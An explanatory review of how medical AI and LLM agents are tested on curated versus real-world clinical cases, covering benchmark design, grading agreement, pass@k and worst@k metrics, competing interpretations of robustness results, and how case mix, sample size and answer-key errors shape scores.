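# Robustness of medical AI on large, varied and uncurated sets of cases

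## How medical AI is tested and how its reliability is scored

Medical AI is software that helps with clinical work such as diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and writing notes. Researchers have worked on it since the 1950s, and for most of that time they have judged it on written-up cases. Recent work mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and answer in text. These models score very well on tidy test questions, but ordinary patients arrive in large numbers, with odd combinations of diseases and gaps in their records. A model is robust if it still performs well on these patients, and whether it appears to do so depends on the kind of test used and how the answers were scored.

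In the simplest set-up, a researcher gives the model a case and a question, and the model replies in text. It writes the reply one token (a piece of a word) at a time and usually picks each token partly at random, so the same case can get a different answer each time. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, but some models, such as OpenAI's o1-preview, do not let the user change it.

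An agent is an LLM with tools. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with fixed marking, that tests agents. The agent starts with an instruction that gives its role, the patient's identifier, the date and the work to deliver, but not the patient's record. It issues a tool call, such as a search for kidney results. Software runs the search and adds the result to the text the model works from, and the model then chooses its next call. Some calls only read the record, while others change it by adding a prescription, a referral or a test order. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps. A task takes 27 tool calls on average. An agent can therefore fail in ways a plain LLM cannot, such as by never looking up a result, or by reasoning correctly and then ordering the wrong dose.

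### The kinds of test

Exam questions are the furthest from practice. The MedQA set comes from the US medical licensing examination and MedMCQA from Indian entrance examinations. In *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2025) treat such sets as quick checks of factual breadth. An exam question supplies every fact the diagnosis requires and lists the right answer among the options, as Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, whereas a doctor on a ward has neither. Exams are still the most common model for a benchmark. In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) sorted 39 medical benchmarks and counted 21 that test knowledge, 15 that test practice and 3 hybrids. They also cite an earlier review of 761 studies,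 only 5% of which used data from real patient care.

A vignette is a short written description of a patient, invented or adapted from a real one, followed by questions. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 models on several kinds of case, including 20 vignettes from a *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) curriculum. Each of these gives information about the patient in four stages: the first presentation, the review of symptoms, the physical examination and the test results. Six more vignettes came from an older study of diagnostic software. Their owners have never released them, so that no system can memorise the answers.

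Published teaching cases describe real patients, usually at length. The best known are NEJM's clinicopathological conferences, in which an expert reasons toward a diagnosis that the hospital has already established. Editors pick these cases because they are hard and instructive. The cases are also public, so a model's training data may include the answers. Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by comparing o1-preview's performance on cases from before and after its training cutoff, and found no significant difference.

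Other tests mark free-text answers against a checklist rather than a single right answer. The most widely used is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Each checklist item has a criterion, a number of points and a verdict of met or not met (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). Points can be negative, so a dangerous remark lowers the score. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, use a similar scheme on 2,069 synthetic clinical questions. In their example, a question about medication in kidney disease has items worth 5, 4 and 3 points, and an answer that meets only the 5-point item scores 5/12, or 0.42.

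Some tests require an AI agent to find the facts it needs in a simulated health record. *MedAgentBench* (2025) has 300 clinician-written tasks and 100 patient profiles, with over 700,000 entries in total. Because most of its tasks take a single step, such as fetching one laboratory value, Liu and colleagues built 100 longer tasks from real consultations in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist a question. The patsubjects' data also come from real records, but the team shifted dates, changed demographic details and adjusted some clinical values for privacy. Physicians reviewed every instruction for clarity.

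Tests on real, unselected patients come closest to practice. For their emergency-room experiment, Brodeur and colleagues drew 80 patients at random from a two-week period at a Boston hospital. The 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), reports on 79 of them and the final paper on 76. The model and two physicians worked from the same text, available at three points: triage by a nurse, evaluation by the emergency doctor, and admission. Fortune (2026) reported that each case appeared as it stood in the record, with no cleanup.

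### What curation takes out

Curating a case means selecting, cleaning or rewriting it before using it as a test. This tends to remove four things.

When authors tidy patient records into test cases, they remove irrelevant detail first. A real record holds old complaints, copied-forward notes and hundreds of normal results. Once these are trimmed, whatever remains is probably a clue, so part of the diagnostic work is already done. Authors also remove contradictions. If one note lists a penicillin allergy and another lists a course of penicillin, a clinician has to decide which to believe, but a system tested on the tidied case does not. Finally, they fill in missing results or leave out patients who lack them, so the evaluation no longer shows whether a system would notice the gap, order the missing test or hold back from a conclusion.

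Healthy patients are the least noticeable omission from test sets built from teaching cases. Every teaching case ends in a diagnosis, so a system that always names a serious disease is not penalized for the false alarms it would raise in healthy people.

Brodeur and colleagues say that testing models on cleaned-up cases may overstate how well they do on messy data. Such tests could also understate performance. NEJM conference cases are much harder than the average admission, so a model could do worse on them than on the patients admitted in a random week. The score also depends on the proportion of each kind of case in the test.

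Selecting cases and editing them are separate, and a study can do one without the other. Hager and colleagues took 2,400 real patients from a hospital database but kept only those with one of four abdominal diseases, whereas in a clinic any diagnosis is possible. The Boston sample had raw text and random selection, but only from patients the hospital then admitted to general medicine or medical intensive care, so it excluded people the emergency room sent home. From the second moment onward, the text also included the treating doctor's written reasoning, which is realistic for a second opinion but much less so for a system working alone.

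### Marking the answers

Marking by exact match takes the fewest resources. A program compares the chosen letter with the key, or checks that the record now contains a prescription with the right drug, dose and frequency. The same answer always gets the same mark. But this method checks only the form of the answer. Wang and colleagues note that a high multiple-choice score can come from flawed reasoning. In free text, a correct diagnosis may go under several names. The same problem arose earlier in programming, where many different programs can do the same job. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) therefore ran tests on programs instead of comparing them with a reference solution, but medical answers can rarely be tested this way.

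Physicians can judge meaning, but they are slow and they disagree. In the Boston experiment, two physicians graded every list of possible diagnoses on the Bond scale, from 0 (nothing close) to 5 (the exact diagnosis is on the list), without knowing whether a human or a model wrote it. They gave the same grade on 496 of 911 lists, or 54%. Researchers usually report such agreement as kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Readers need both kappa and the raw agreement rate, because kappa can be low even when graders mostly agree. Kappa in the paper ranges from 0.26 to 0.89 across experiments. The lowest value comes from the grading of suggested tests, where the two physicians agreed 87% of the time. Nearly all the suggestions got the top mark, so chance alone would have produced most of that agreement. The emergency lists have a higher kappa, 0.51, with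 only 54% raw agreement.

The third way is to have another model grade the answers, which is how most large checklist tests work. Ye and colleagues list several biases of model graders, which tend to favour longer answers, answers in a certain position and answers like their own. The last bias is a concern in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, where DeepSeek-R1 was both the grader and one of the six models tested.

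Model graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested the model Gemma-4-31B on 29,511 HealthBench judgements that physicians had also made. On macro F1, a 0-to-1 measure of agreement that counts "met" and "not met" equally, the model scored 0.698 and the physicians 0.672. On 411 cancer-care criteria, Wang and colleagues found that their grader scored 0.601 and the physicians 0.625. These results are reassuring about the graders, but they also show that qualified people often interpret the criteria differently.

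HealthBench scores also change with the grader. *MeditronFO* compared its own grades for one model with those OpenAI had published and found that the gap varied with the type of criterion. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable, and no single correction removes the gap.

### Four things that go by the name of robustness

A claim that a system "is not robust" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

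*Accuracy on new kinds of case* is how well a model that handles textbook pneumonia, for example, does on a rare disease or an unedited note. Researchers measure it by scoring the same model on both familiar and new cases. *Consistency* is whether a system gives the same answer across repeated runs of one case, and a system can be perfectly consistent and always wrong. *Degradation* is a gradual fall in performance as some load grows, such as the length of the record or the number of tasks. *Reasoning collapse* is a sharp breakdown once that load passes some point.

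In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow a similar division from aviation and nuclear engineering, where regulators assess separately whether a system repeats its behaviour and whether it "degrades gracefully" when conditions worsen. Average accuracy measures neither property. An agent that fails the same 20% of tasks every time has the same average accuracy as one that fails a random 20%, but a hospital could route the failing tasks to a doctor only if it knew in advance which ones they were.

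One measure of robustness is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. It is simple, but it can miss changes that cancel out. If rewording the questions turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, the ratio stays at 1. Testing with only a short record and a long one can show that accuracy drops, but scores at several lengths in between are needed to show whether it drops gradually or suddenly.

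### pass@1, pass@k, pass^k and worst@k

Four scores summarise repeated attempts. Suppose a benchmark has *T* tasks, the system attempts each one *n* times, and task *t* succeeds *c*ₜ times. The plain success rate is

$$\text{pass@}1=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t}{n}$$

The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is pass@k, for which Chen and colleagues gave the standard estimate:

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-\frac{\binom{n-c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

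The fraction counts the ways of drawing *k* attempts that all failed, out of all the ways of drawing *k* attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a test of customer-service agents, turned the question round and asked for the chance that all *k* attempts succeed:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\binom{c_t}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

These three need a verdict of pass or fail. Where answers get graded marks, worst@k gives the mark to expect from the worst of *k* answers. With the *n* marks for a task in rising order, *s*₍₁₎ being the lowest,

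$$\text{worst@}k=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n-k+1}s_{t,(i)}\,\frac{\binom{n-i}{k-1}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

When *k* equals *n*, this score is the lowest mark for each task, averaged over tasks. Wang and colleagues used it on 60 cases with ten answers each.

Take three tasks, three attempts at each, marks out of 100 and a pass mark of 70.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Passes |
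|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 90 | 80 | 3 |
| B | 90 | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| C | 30 | 80 | 40 | 1 |

Six of nine attempts pass, so pass@1 is 67%. Every task has at least one pass, which makes pass@3 100%. Only task A passes every time, so pass^3 is 33%. The lowest marks are 80, 40 and 30, and worst@3 is their average, 50. The formulas also cover smaller *k*:

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
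| pass@k | 67% | 89% | 100% |
| pass^k | 67% | 44% | 33% |
| worst@k | 70 | 57 | 50 |

The same nine answers can be reported as a score of 100% or 33%, depending on the metric. Pass@k makes a system look more reliable than it would be in clinical use. Chen and colleagues describe it as the best of *k* samples, picked by an oracle that already knows the tests, and clinicians have no such oracle. Inconsistency appears as a gap between pass@1 and pass^k. A low pass^k does not by itself prove inconsistency, because a system that is bad at the tasks will also have one. A system that always solved the same two thirds of its tasks would score 67% on both pass@1 and pass^3, while one with a two-thirds chance on every task would have a pass@1 of 67% but a pass^3 of about 30%.

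The estimates assume that attempts are independent and that *n* is reasonably large compared with *k*, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses for pass@k. Attempts are not independent if a case is run again in the same session with the earlier answer still in view. A large *n* is harder to achieve when attempts are expensive. Chen and colleagues drew 200 samples per programming problem, while Liu and colleagues ran each of their long clinical tasks three times and reported pass^3. Grading errors also have a larger effect as *k* grows. If a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct answers at random, an agent that is always right will score 95% on pass@1 but only 86% on pass^3.

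## Three views of what the test results show

Researchers who accept the same test scores still disagree about what they mean. In the "shortcut view", high scores overstate ability because models rely on familiar patterns and fail when a case departs from them. In the "trials view", current models already handle messy clinical data, and the next step is to try them on patients in controlled trials. In the "set-up view", much of the measured fragility comes from faulty tests or from how people set a system up, so better tests and better engineering would remove it.

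A researcher can hold more than one of these views. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft co-wrote both *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), a forceful statement of the shortcut view, and the emergency-room study by Brodeur and colleagues, the main evidence for the trials view.

### The shortcut view

Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) point out in *From Small to Large* that a model may answer an exam question by reasoning through the case, recognising the answer among the options, or remembering the question from its training data, and that all three earn the same mark. Gu and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "pneumonia" only because a productive cough and a fever often appear alongside that word in its training text. They call this shortcut learning. It works when new cases resemble old ones, but the worry is that many patients' cases do not.

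Researchers can test for shortcuts by changing something that should make no medical difference and checking whether the model's answer changes. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that if a model truly reasons, it should do just as well when "None of the other answers" replaces the correct option. All six models they tested did worse, by 9 to 38 percentage points, though the two reasoning models' scores fell least. Gu and colleagues removed the images from questions that clinicians had judged unanswerable without them, and GPT-5 still got 38% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

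Newer models show a similar weakness. In September 2026, Nananukul and Kejriwal tested twelve models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus, on 2,576 exam questions with and without the answer options. Average accuracy was 82.3% with the options and 50.9% without, and each model's accuracy fell by 24 to 40 percentage points.

Shortcuts probably don't explain all of this large drop. Open-ended questions are harder for people too, and neither Bedi's team nor Nananukul and Kejriwal gave the altered questions to doctors for comparison. Without the options, a question about the best next step can also have several defensible answers, but only the one in the answer key is marked correct.

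The same experiment is evidence against the simplest version of the shortcut view, that models have memorised the tests. Nananukul and Kejriwal showed each model only the answer options and asked it to reconstruct the question. The best models managed this about a quarter of the time, which is a lot for specific clinical cases, although a model can sometimes infer a question from distinctive options. On questions that a model could not reconstruct, its accuracy was lower by an average of 7.4 points with the options and 14.5 points without them. Remembering the exact question therefore helps, but questions that a model had both reconstructed and answered correctly made up at most 25% of the total, so most of the score comes from something else.

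Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, gave seven models 240 cases, first as clean summaries and then with changes such as added noise, emotional language or contradictions. All seven did about equally well on the clean versions. When a case contained a contradiction, such as a patient who denied drinking although blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver damage, GPT-5 reversed 27% of the judgements it had previously got right, compared with 6% for DeepSeek. These percentages come from fewer than 40 cases per model. GPT-5 was also the best of the seven at extracting the relevant facts from noisy accounts, so "brittle" is too broad a description of it.

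The strongest evidence against the shortcut view would be a model that scores as well on randomly drawn patients with unedited records as on exam-style cases of similar difficulty, and that gives the same answers when someone rewords the case. Gu and colleagues already concede that newer models, which did better than older ones even under their stress tests, show a real but modest gain in capability.

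### The trials view

Brodeur and colleagues instead compare a model with doctors who have the same information. In their emergency-room sample, OpenAI's o1 outperformed both attending physicians. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told NPR that "it works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department" (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*). On rare and complicated illness, the team points to the *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences, where o1-preview also did very well. Arjun Manrai, another senior author, described these cases as full of "arcane or distracting matter" (Harvard Magazine, *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows*).

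The case for trials also rests on timing. OpenAI released o1 at the end of 2024. Smithsonian Magazine quoted co-author Thomas Buckley calling that "ancient history", and the team expects newer models to do at least as well. People are already using these systems. Harvard Magazine cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of clinicians consulted an LLM for second opinions. In another large survey, more than half of American adults said they had put their own health information into one, according to a First Opinion piece in STAT co-written by Raj Manrai of Harvard Medical School. If so, the realistic alternative to a trial is often unmeasured use.

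Brodeur also told Fortune that models now score close to 100% on multiple-choice tests, so researchers can no longer use the tests to track progress. This is roughly true of US licensing questions, on which the best models in Nananukul and Kejriwal's tests scored 94.7%. On Indian entrance questions, the best score was 83.8%, below the 90% scored by human experts.

The team is more cautious than some headlines suggested. Its 2024 preprint called the model's performance "superhuman", but the team dropped the word from the final paper and kept its call for trials, which would measure safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. The team also has concerns besides its warning about cleaned-up cases. Brodeur told Fortune that the model tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can harm patients. Rodman doubts that it would have done as well on the records of someone who had spent a month in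 hospital.

A second study on real patients points the same way. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in October 2025 on patients from a large public hospital in South Africa. All ten scored higher on average than the diagnoses that doctors had recorded on the wards. Scores for diagnosis and clinical reasoning were also closely correlated (rank correlation 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match), which is hard to explain if the models were guessing well from surface cues. However, a jury of three LLMs gave both scores, and a grader that sees a correct diagnosis may score the reasoning behind it more generously. The team also excluded patients whose cases were too simple or whose records lacked a basic history or an essential scan, so the test set was filtered.

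The most serious objection to the Boston study came from Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Xing noted that the paper does not analyse where or for whom the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients or people who don't speak English, and the average would not show this. The sample of 76 patients was too small for any breakdown to settle the question. The trials view would be hard to defend if a larger random sample showed the model doing worse than doctors for some sizeable group of patients, or if doctors in a trial did no better with the model than without it.

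### The set-up view

A system may fail a test case because of a fault in the model, the test, or the software and instructions around the model. On this view, researchers blame the model too quickly.

Some apparent failures are errors in the answer key. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited a widely used test of medical score calculation and judged at least 27% of its reference answers to be wrong or impossible to compute. The original key understated the accuracy of frontier models by 16 to 23 points. Other failures come from the way people organise the work. Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, gave models batches of 80 small tasks. Accuracy was 17% when one agent did all the tasks in a single session and 65% when each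 task had its own agent. They suggest that the separate agents did better because each read only the material for its own task.

These two findings support different conclusions. If the answer key is wrong, the model did not fail. If a crowded session lowers accuracy, the failure is real for any hospital that runs its system that way, even though a remedy exists. The remedy was incomplete, since the separate agents had scored 91% on batches of five. The tasks were searches, data extraction and dose calculations, so the results provide little evidence about clinical reasoning.

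There is direct evidence that flawed tests don't explain every failure. If bad questions caused most failures, different models should fail on the same ones. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 worst cases of each model and found an average Jaccard similarity (the number of cases on both lists divided by the number on either) of 0.24, which means that two models shared roughly 39 of their 100 worst cases on average. The paper attributes the failures to gaps in particular models. Invented facts and missing knowledge played only a small part for the leading models. The most common error was neglecting the patient's circumstances, such as a second illness that rules out the usual treatment. This looks a lot like the failure that the shortcut view describes, in which a model gives the standard answer for an atypical patient.

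Another weakness of the set-up view is that its supporters can always blame a failure on the set-up after the fact. A repair counts as evidence for the view only if it works on new cases that nobody used to design it. Failures would count against the view if they persisted after physicians had checked the answer key and each case had been given its own session with only the relevant records.

### What each view predicts

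The authors stated only a few of the predictions below, such as Rodman's doubt about long hospital stays. The others follow from the premises.

| | Shortcut view | Trials view | Set-up view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected patients | Accuracy falls well below exam level, most of all for unusual presentations | The model matches or beats doctors who read the same record | Case mix and errors in the key explain much of any drop |
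| Rare diseases | A large drop, because the training text holds few examples | The model keeps its lead, since no doctor has seen every rare disease | A corrected key and a search tool recover much of the loss |
| Long records | Irrelevant text pulls the model toward the wrong pattern | Results weaken for very long stays | Accuracy recovers when software passes on only the relevant pages |
| Many steps | Errors pile up and the model rarely notices | No clear prediction | A separate agent and a check for each step prevent most failures |
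| Repeated runs | Small changes in wording change the answer | Answers vary, but little enough for use as a second opinion | Fixed instructions and a vote over several runs remove most of the variation |

Part of the disagreement comes from using different baselines. Supporters of the shortcut view compare a model with its own score on clean cases, while Brodeur and colleagues compare it with doctors. A model could score 30 points lower on messy records than on clean cases and still outperform the physician on duty.

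Two findings from April 2026 show how easily this causes confusion. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes and found them weakest at differential diagnosis, the list of possible explanations a doctor draws up before the answer is clear. Brodeur and colleagues found that o1's lead over doctors was widest at triage, when the least information is available. But o1's accuracy was also lowest at triage, and doctors found that stage even harder. To separate the two claims, a study would have to test doctors and models on both the clean and the messy versions of the same cases.

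The views part on eight questions:

- **How much of a score comes from the test set itself?** The set-up view depends on this being a large share. Correcting a test can also lower scores, for example if the old version gave away clues.
- **Does accuracy carry over to unselected patients and unedited text?** The shortcut and trials views differ most sharply here, and the comparison with doctors matters as much as the drop from clean cases.
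- **Does accuracy hold for rare diseases?** Good results on published cases could reflect wide knowledge or familiar text, so the useful evidence comes from patients whom nobody has written about.
- **Does accuracy hold when the patient record is long?** All three views allow for some loss, but only the set-up view implies that trimming the record would fix most of it.
- **Does accuracy hold through tasks with many steps?** The Boston study asked for a list of diagnoses at fixed moments, which is far simpler than investigating a patient and placing the orders.
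- **Does accuracy fall when many cases share one session?** If so, it matters whether separate sessions restore it fully and whether this also works for clinical reasoning.
- **Does the same case get the same answer?** Random variation between runs is easier to fix than an answer that changes whenever a patient tells the story differently.
- **Does the reasoning break down, or only the final answer?** *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) found that four open models often reached the right exam answer while rejecting another option for a wrong reason.

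## How the size and mix of a test set change the score

Two hospitals could test the same model with the same instructions and grader and get accuracies of 85% and 50% only because their patients differ. This complicates all three views, because a drop in accuracy between two tests looks like fragility whether the model or the choice of cases caused it.

### Case mix

Suppose that a model gets 90% of common diseases right and 40% of rare ones. Its overall accuracy is an average in which each kind of case counts in proportion to its share of the test set:

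$$A=\sum_i w_i\,a_i$$

A model's overall accuracy is the sum of *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ over all kinds of case, where *a*ᵢ is its accuracy on one kind and *w*ᵢ is that kind's share of the test set. Suppose a model is 90% accurate on common diseases and 40% accurate on rare ones. If one tenth of the cases are rare diseases, it scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 40% = 85%. If four fifths are rare, it scores 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 40% = 50%.

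The mix of common and rare diseases can also change which model scores higher, and each ranking is correct for the patients in that set. A second model that gets 80% of common diseases and 60% of rare ones right would score lower than the first model on the first set (78% against 85%) and higher on the second (64% against 50%).

If researchers publish accuracy for each kind of case, and not only an overall score, a hospital can estimate the accuracy for its own mix by weighting each figure by that kind's share of its cases. This estimate still assumes that a rare disease is about as hard to spot in the test as on the ward, which is doubtful when editors picked the test cases for teaching.

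The mix of tasks affects the score in the same way as the mix of diseases. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) introduced MedHELM, a suite of 37 benchmarks for tasks ranging from diagnosis to billing, and reported results for nine models from 2024 and early 2025. Most of them did best at writing clinical notes and communicating with patients, and worst at administration. Llama 3.3, for example, scored 0.81 out of 1 on patient communication and 0.53 on administration. Some of that gap may come from the grading method, since a jury of three LLMs graded the free-text tasks, while tasks with fixed answers were scored by exact matching. The top model also varied by task, with DeepSeek R1 first in patient communication and o3-mini first in clinical decision support and research assistance.

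Even on a fixed set of tasks, the ranking of models depends on how the results are combined. MedHELM ranks models by win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons a model wins against the others. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a higher win rate than GPT-4o, 63% against 58%, but a slightly lower average score, 0.73 against 0.74. This can happen when a model wins often by small margins and loses a few times by large ones. The average also depends on the mix of benchmarks, since twelve of the 37 concern clinical decisions and only five concern administration.

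The paper also compares MedHELM with general-purpose rankings. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from the 86th percentile on general tests to the 44th on medical ones, and GPT-4o fell from the 80th to the 56th. Because the ranking has just nine models, one place is worth 11 percentile points, and Gemini's fall amounts to only about four places.

By 5 February 2026, newer models had taken the lead on the MedHELM leaderboard. GPT-5 was first with a win rate of 0.703, just ahead of o4-mini at 0.697, according to *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a question on the forecasting site Good Judgment Open. GPT-5's win rate isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek R1's earlier 66%, because a win rate depends on which other models are included, and those had changed.

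Version 4.0.0 of Stanford AIMS's MedHELM suite covers 13 models. *MedHELM MedQA* lists its licensing-exam questions as saturated, meaning the models score too close to the maximum for the test to separate them. *MedHELM EHRSQL* lists its task, turning a clinical question into a database query, as not saturated. A leaderboard that weights both tasks equally therefore counts tiny differences on the exam as much as real differences on the queries.

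Even a very large test set requires a choice of weights. *BRIDGE*, from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital, has more than a million samples from 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages, and its team had run 107 models on it by 8 April 2026. Anyone who averages scores over such a set has to decide whether to weight each sample or each task equally. If every sample has equal weight, a few large tasks can largely determine the average.

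### How many cases are enough

Even with the right mix, a score from a small sample is partly luck. Researchers usually express this with a 95% interval, a range constructed so that it would contain the true accuracy in 95% of repeated samples. For an observed accuracy *p* on *n* independent cases, the simple version is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The Wilson interval is a refined estimate of a score's uncertainty that works better for small samples. If a model gets 51 of the 76 patients in the Boston emergency-room sample right, its score is 67%, with a Wilson interval from about 56% to 77%. A doctor who scored 60% on a sample of that size might be worse than the model, equal to it or better. With about 4,900 cases, as in a rare-disease test covered in a later section, a score of 25% is uncertain by only 1.2 points either way. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number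 of cases, so halving it takes four times as many.

The confidence interval reflects only the chance variation from drawing a particular set of cases from one source. Five thousand exam questions give a precise estimate of accuracy on exam questions, but the interval does not measure how accurate the model would be on patients.

When a model makes no errors, the simple formula wrongly gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three gives an upper limit instead. If the true failure rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so after *n* cases without a failure, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. A model that makes no dangerous errors in 76 patients could still make one in every 25 patients. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure.

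Even a large test set may have few cases of each disease. If 4,900 cases cover 1,000 diseases, each disease has about five. A model that gets four of the five right for one disease has an accuracy of 80% on it, with a Wilson interval from 38% to 96%. Such a set can show that a model is weak on rare diseases in general, but not which rare diseases it is weak on.

All of these formulas assume independent cases, and many test sets don't have them. In the benchmark *ClinLens* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents analyse one patient's hospital data, including notes, scans and heart tracings. It has 126 tasks, but the team made them from 20 templates, with six or seven patients for each. For the detailed analysis, the team used ten set-ups, each pairing GPT-5.6 Luna or Gemini 3.7 Flash with one of five ways of organising the agent's work. On 16 of the 20 templates, none of the ten set-ups got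 a single answer right. On the other four, they were right 41%, 85%, 92% and 98% of the time. Knowing the template is nearly enough to predict the result, so a seventh patient from the same template adds little information.

Statisticians account for this with an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

In this formula, *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). The ClinLens results imply a correlation of roughly 0.8, so the 126 tasks are equivalent to about 24 independent ones. The uncertainty around the pooled accuracy of 15% then grows from about 6 percentage points either way to about 14. This correction applies when estimating how these agents would do on new types of analysis. For new patients within the same 20 templates, the 126 tasks are equivalent to more than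 24 independent ones.

The same problem arises when a benchmark asks several questions about one patient, or includes several rewritten versions of one case.

### Cases that earlier models failed

Some developers build a hard test by running existing models on a large pool of cases and keeping the ones the models get wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, and it means models take longer to reach near-perfect scores. But the resulting score no longer estimates performance on any group of patients.

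ClinLens is a stress test of this general kind. Its tasks come mainly from analyses that had proved difficult, and Zhu and colleagues write that the scores describe "this stress suite" rather than a random sample of clinical analyses. The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol working through the coding tool Codex, completed 86% of the tasks, gave the right final answer on 54%, and passed every check on its method on 29%. These figures do not measure how often an agent would succeed at a hospital's routine data work.

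The score depends heavily on the choice of templates. Across the ten set-ups in the detailed analysis, all 194 correct answers came from four templates. If the benchmark had contained only those four, the same runs would have scored 78% instead of 15%.

Keeping only the questions that a model missed also biases the comparison against that model. In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) gave OpenAI's o1 the 1,273 MedQA test questions in January 2025, and it missed 63. They set aside 26 of these as faulty and gave the other 37 to three more models two months later. OpenAI's o3-mini got 49% right, GPT-4.5 41% and DeepSeek-R1 38%. On a benchmark made of these 37 questions, o1 would score zero, although it got 95% of the full set right. The other three models might have missed just as many questions in the full set, but different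 ones.

Some of a model's failures are chance errors that a second run would correct. Keeping only the cases that models failed therefore makes the models used for filtering look worse than they are, and makes their successors look like bigger improvements than they are. The filter also helps doctors who take the same test, because it removes cases that are easy for models but not those that are easy for doctors. If doctors beat models on such a set, that is weak evidence for the shortcut view unless they also win on the unfiltered pool.

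### Errors in the answer key

Another problem with filtering is that a harder test built from a good model's apparent errors will contain a larger share of faulty questions, because the model gets most of the sound ones right. The 26 questions that Liu, Liu and Wright set aside made up only 2% of the full test but 41% of o1's misses.

The researchers found the faults by tracing each missed question back to the exam-preparation website it came from. Fourteen questions had lost an essential image when they were copied into MedQA. One describes a woman with heartburn, a chronic cough and hand pain that gets worse in winter, and the original included a chest scan that a reader needs to reach the keyed answer. Twelve more were ambiguous, and the websites had since corrected them, but the corrections never reached MedQA. In one, a baby has a heart murmur and trouble feeding, and the keyed answer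 is a missing piece of chromosome 22. The website later added muscle spasms during a blood pressure reading, a typical sign of that condition, because the original description also fitted other causes.

Errors in the key limit the score that a good model can reach. If a fraction *e* of the answers are wrong, a model with true accuracy *a* scores

$$A_{\text{observed}}=(1-e)\,a+e\,m$$

where *m* is how often the model happens to give the key's wrong answer. A model that is always right has *m* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. With 5% of the key wrong, perfect work earns 95%. A model that scores above that limit has matched some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it saw the answers in training.

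As models improve, faults in the answer key account for a larger share of their errors. Suppose 2% of the questions are faulty and every model loses the mark on them. Those questions make up about 9% of the errors of a model that gets 20% of the sound questions wrong, but about half the errors of a model that gets only 2% wrong. A faulty key that hardly mattered for the models of 2023 can therefore determine how the best models rank now, which is a good reason to ignore small gaps on a saturated exam.

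Removing the 26 faulty questions raises o1's score from 95% to 97%. The true correction could be smaller, because the researchers checked only the questions that o1 missed, and such a check can only raise the score. Faulty questions that o1 got "right" by guessing, or by making the same mistake as the answer key, still count in its favour. Auditors should also check a random sample of the answers marked correct.

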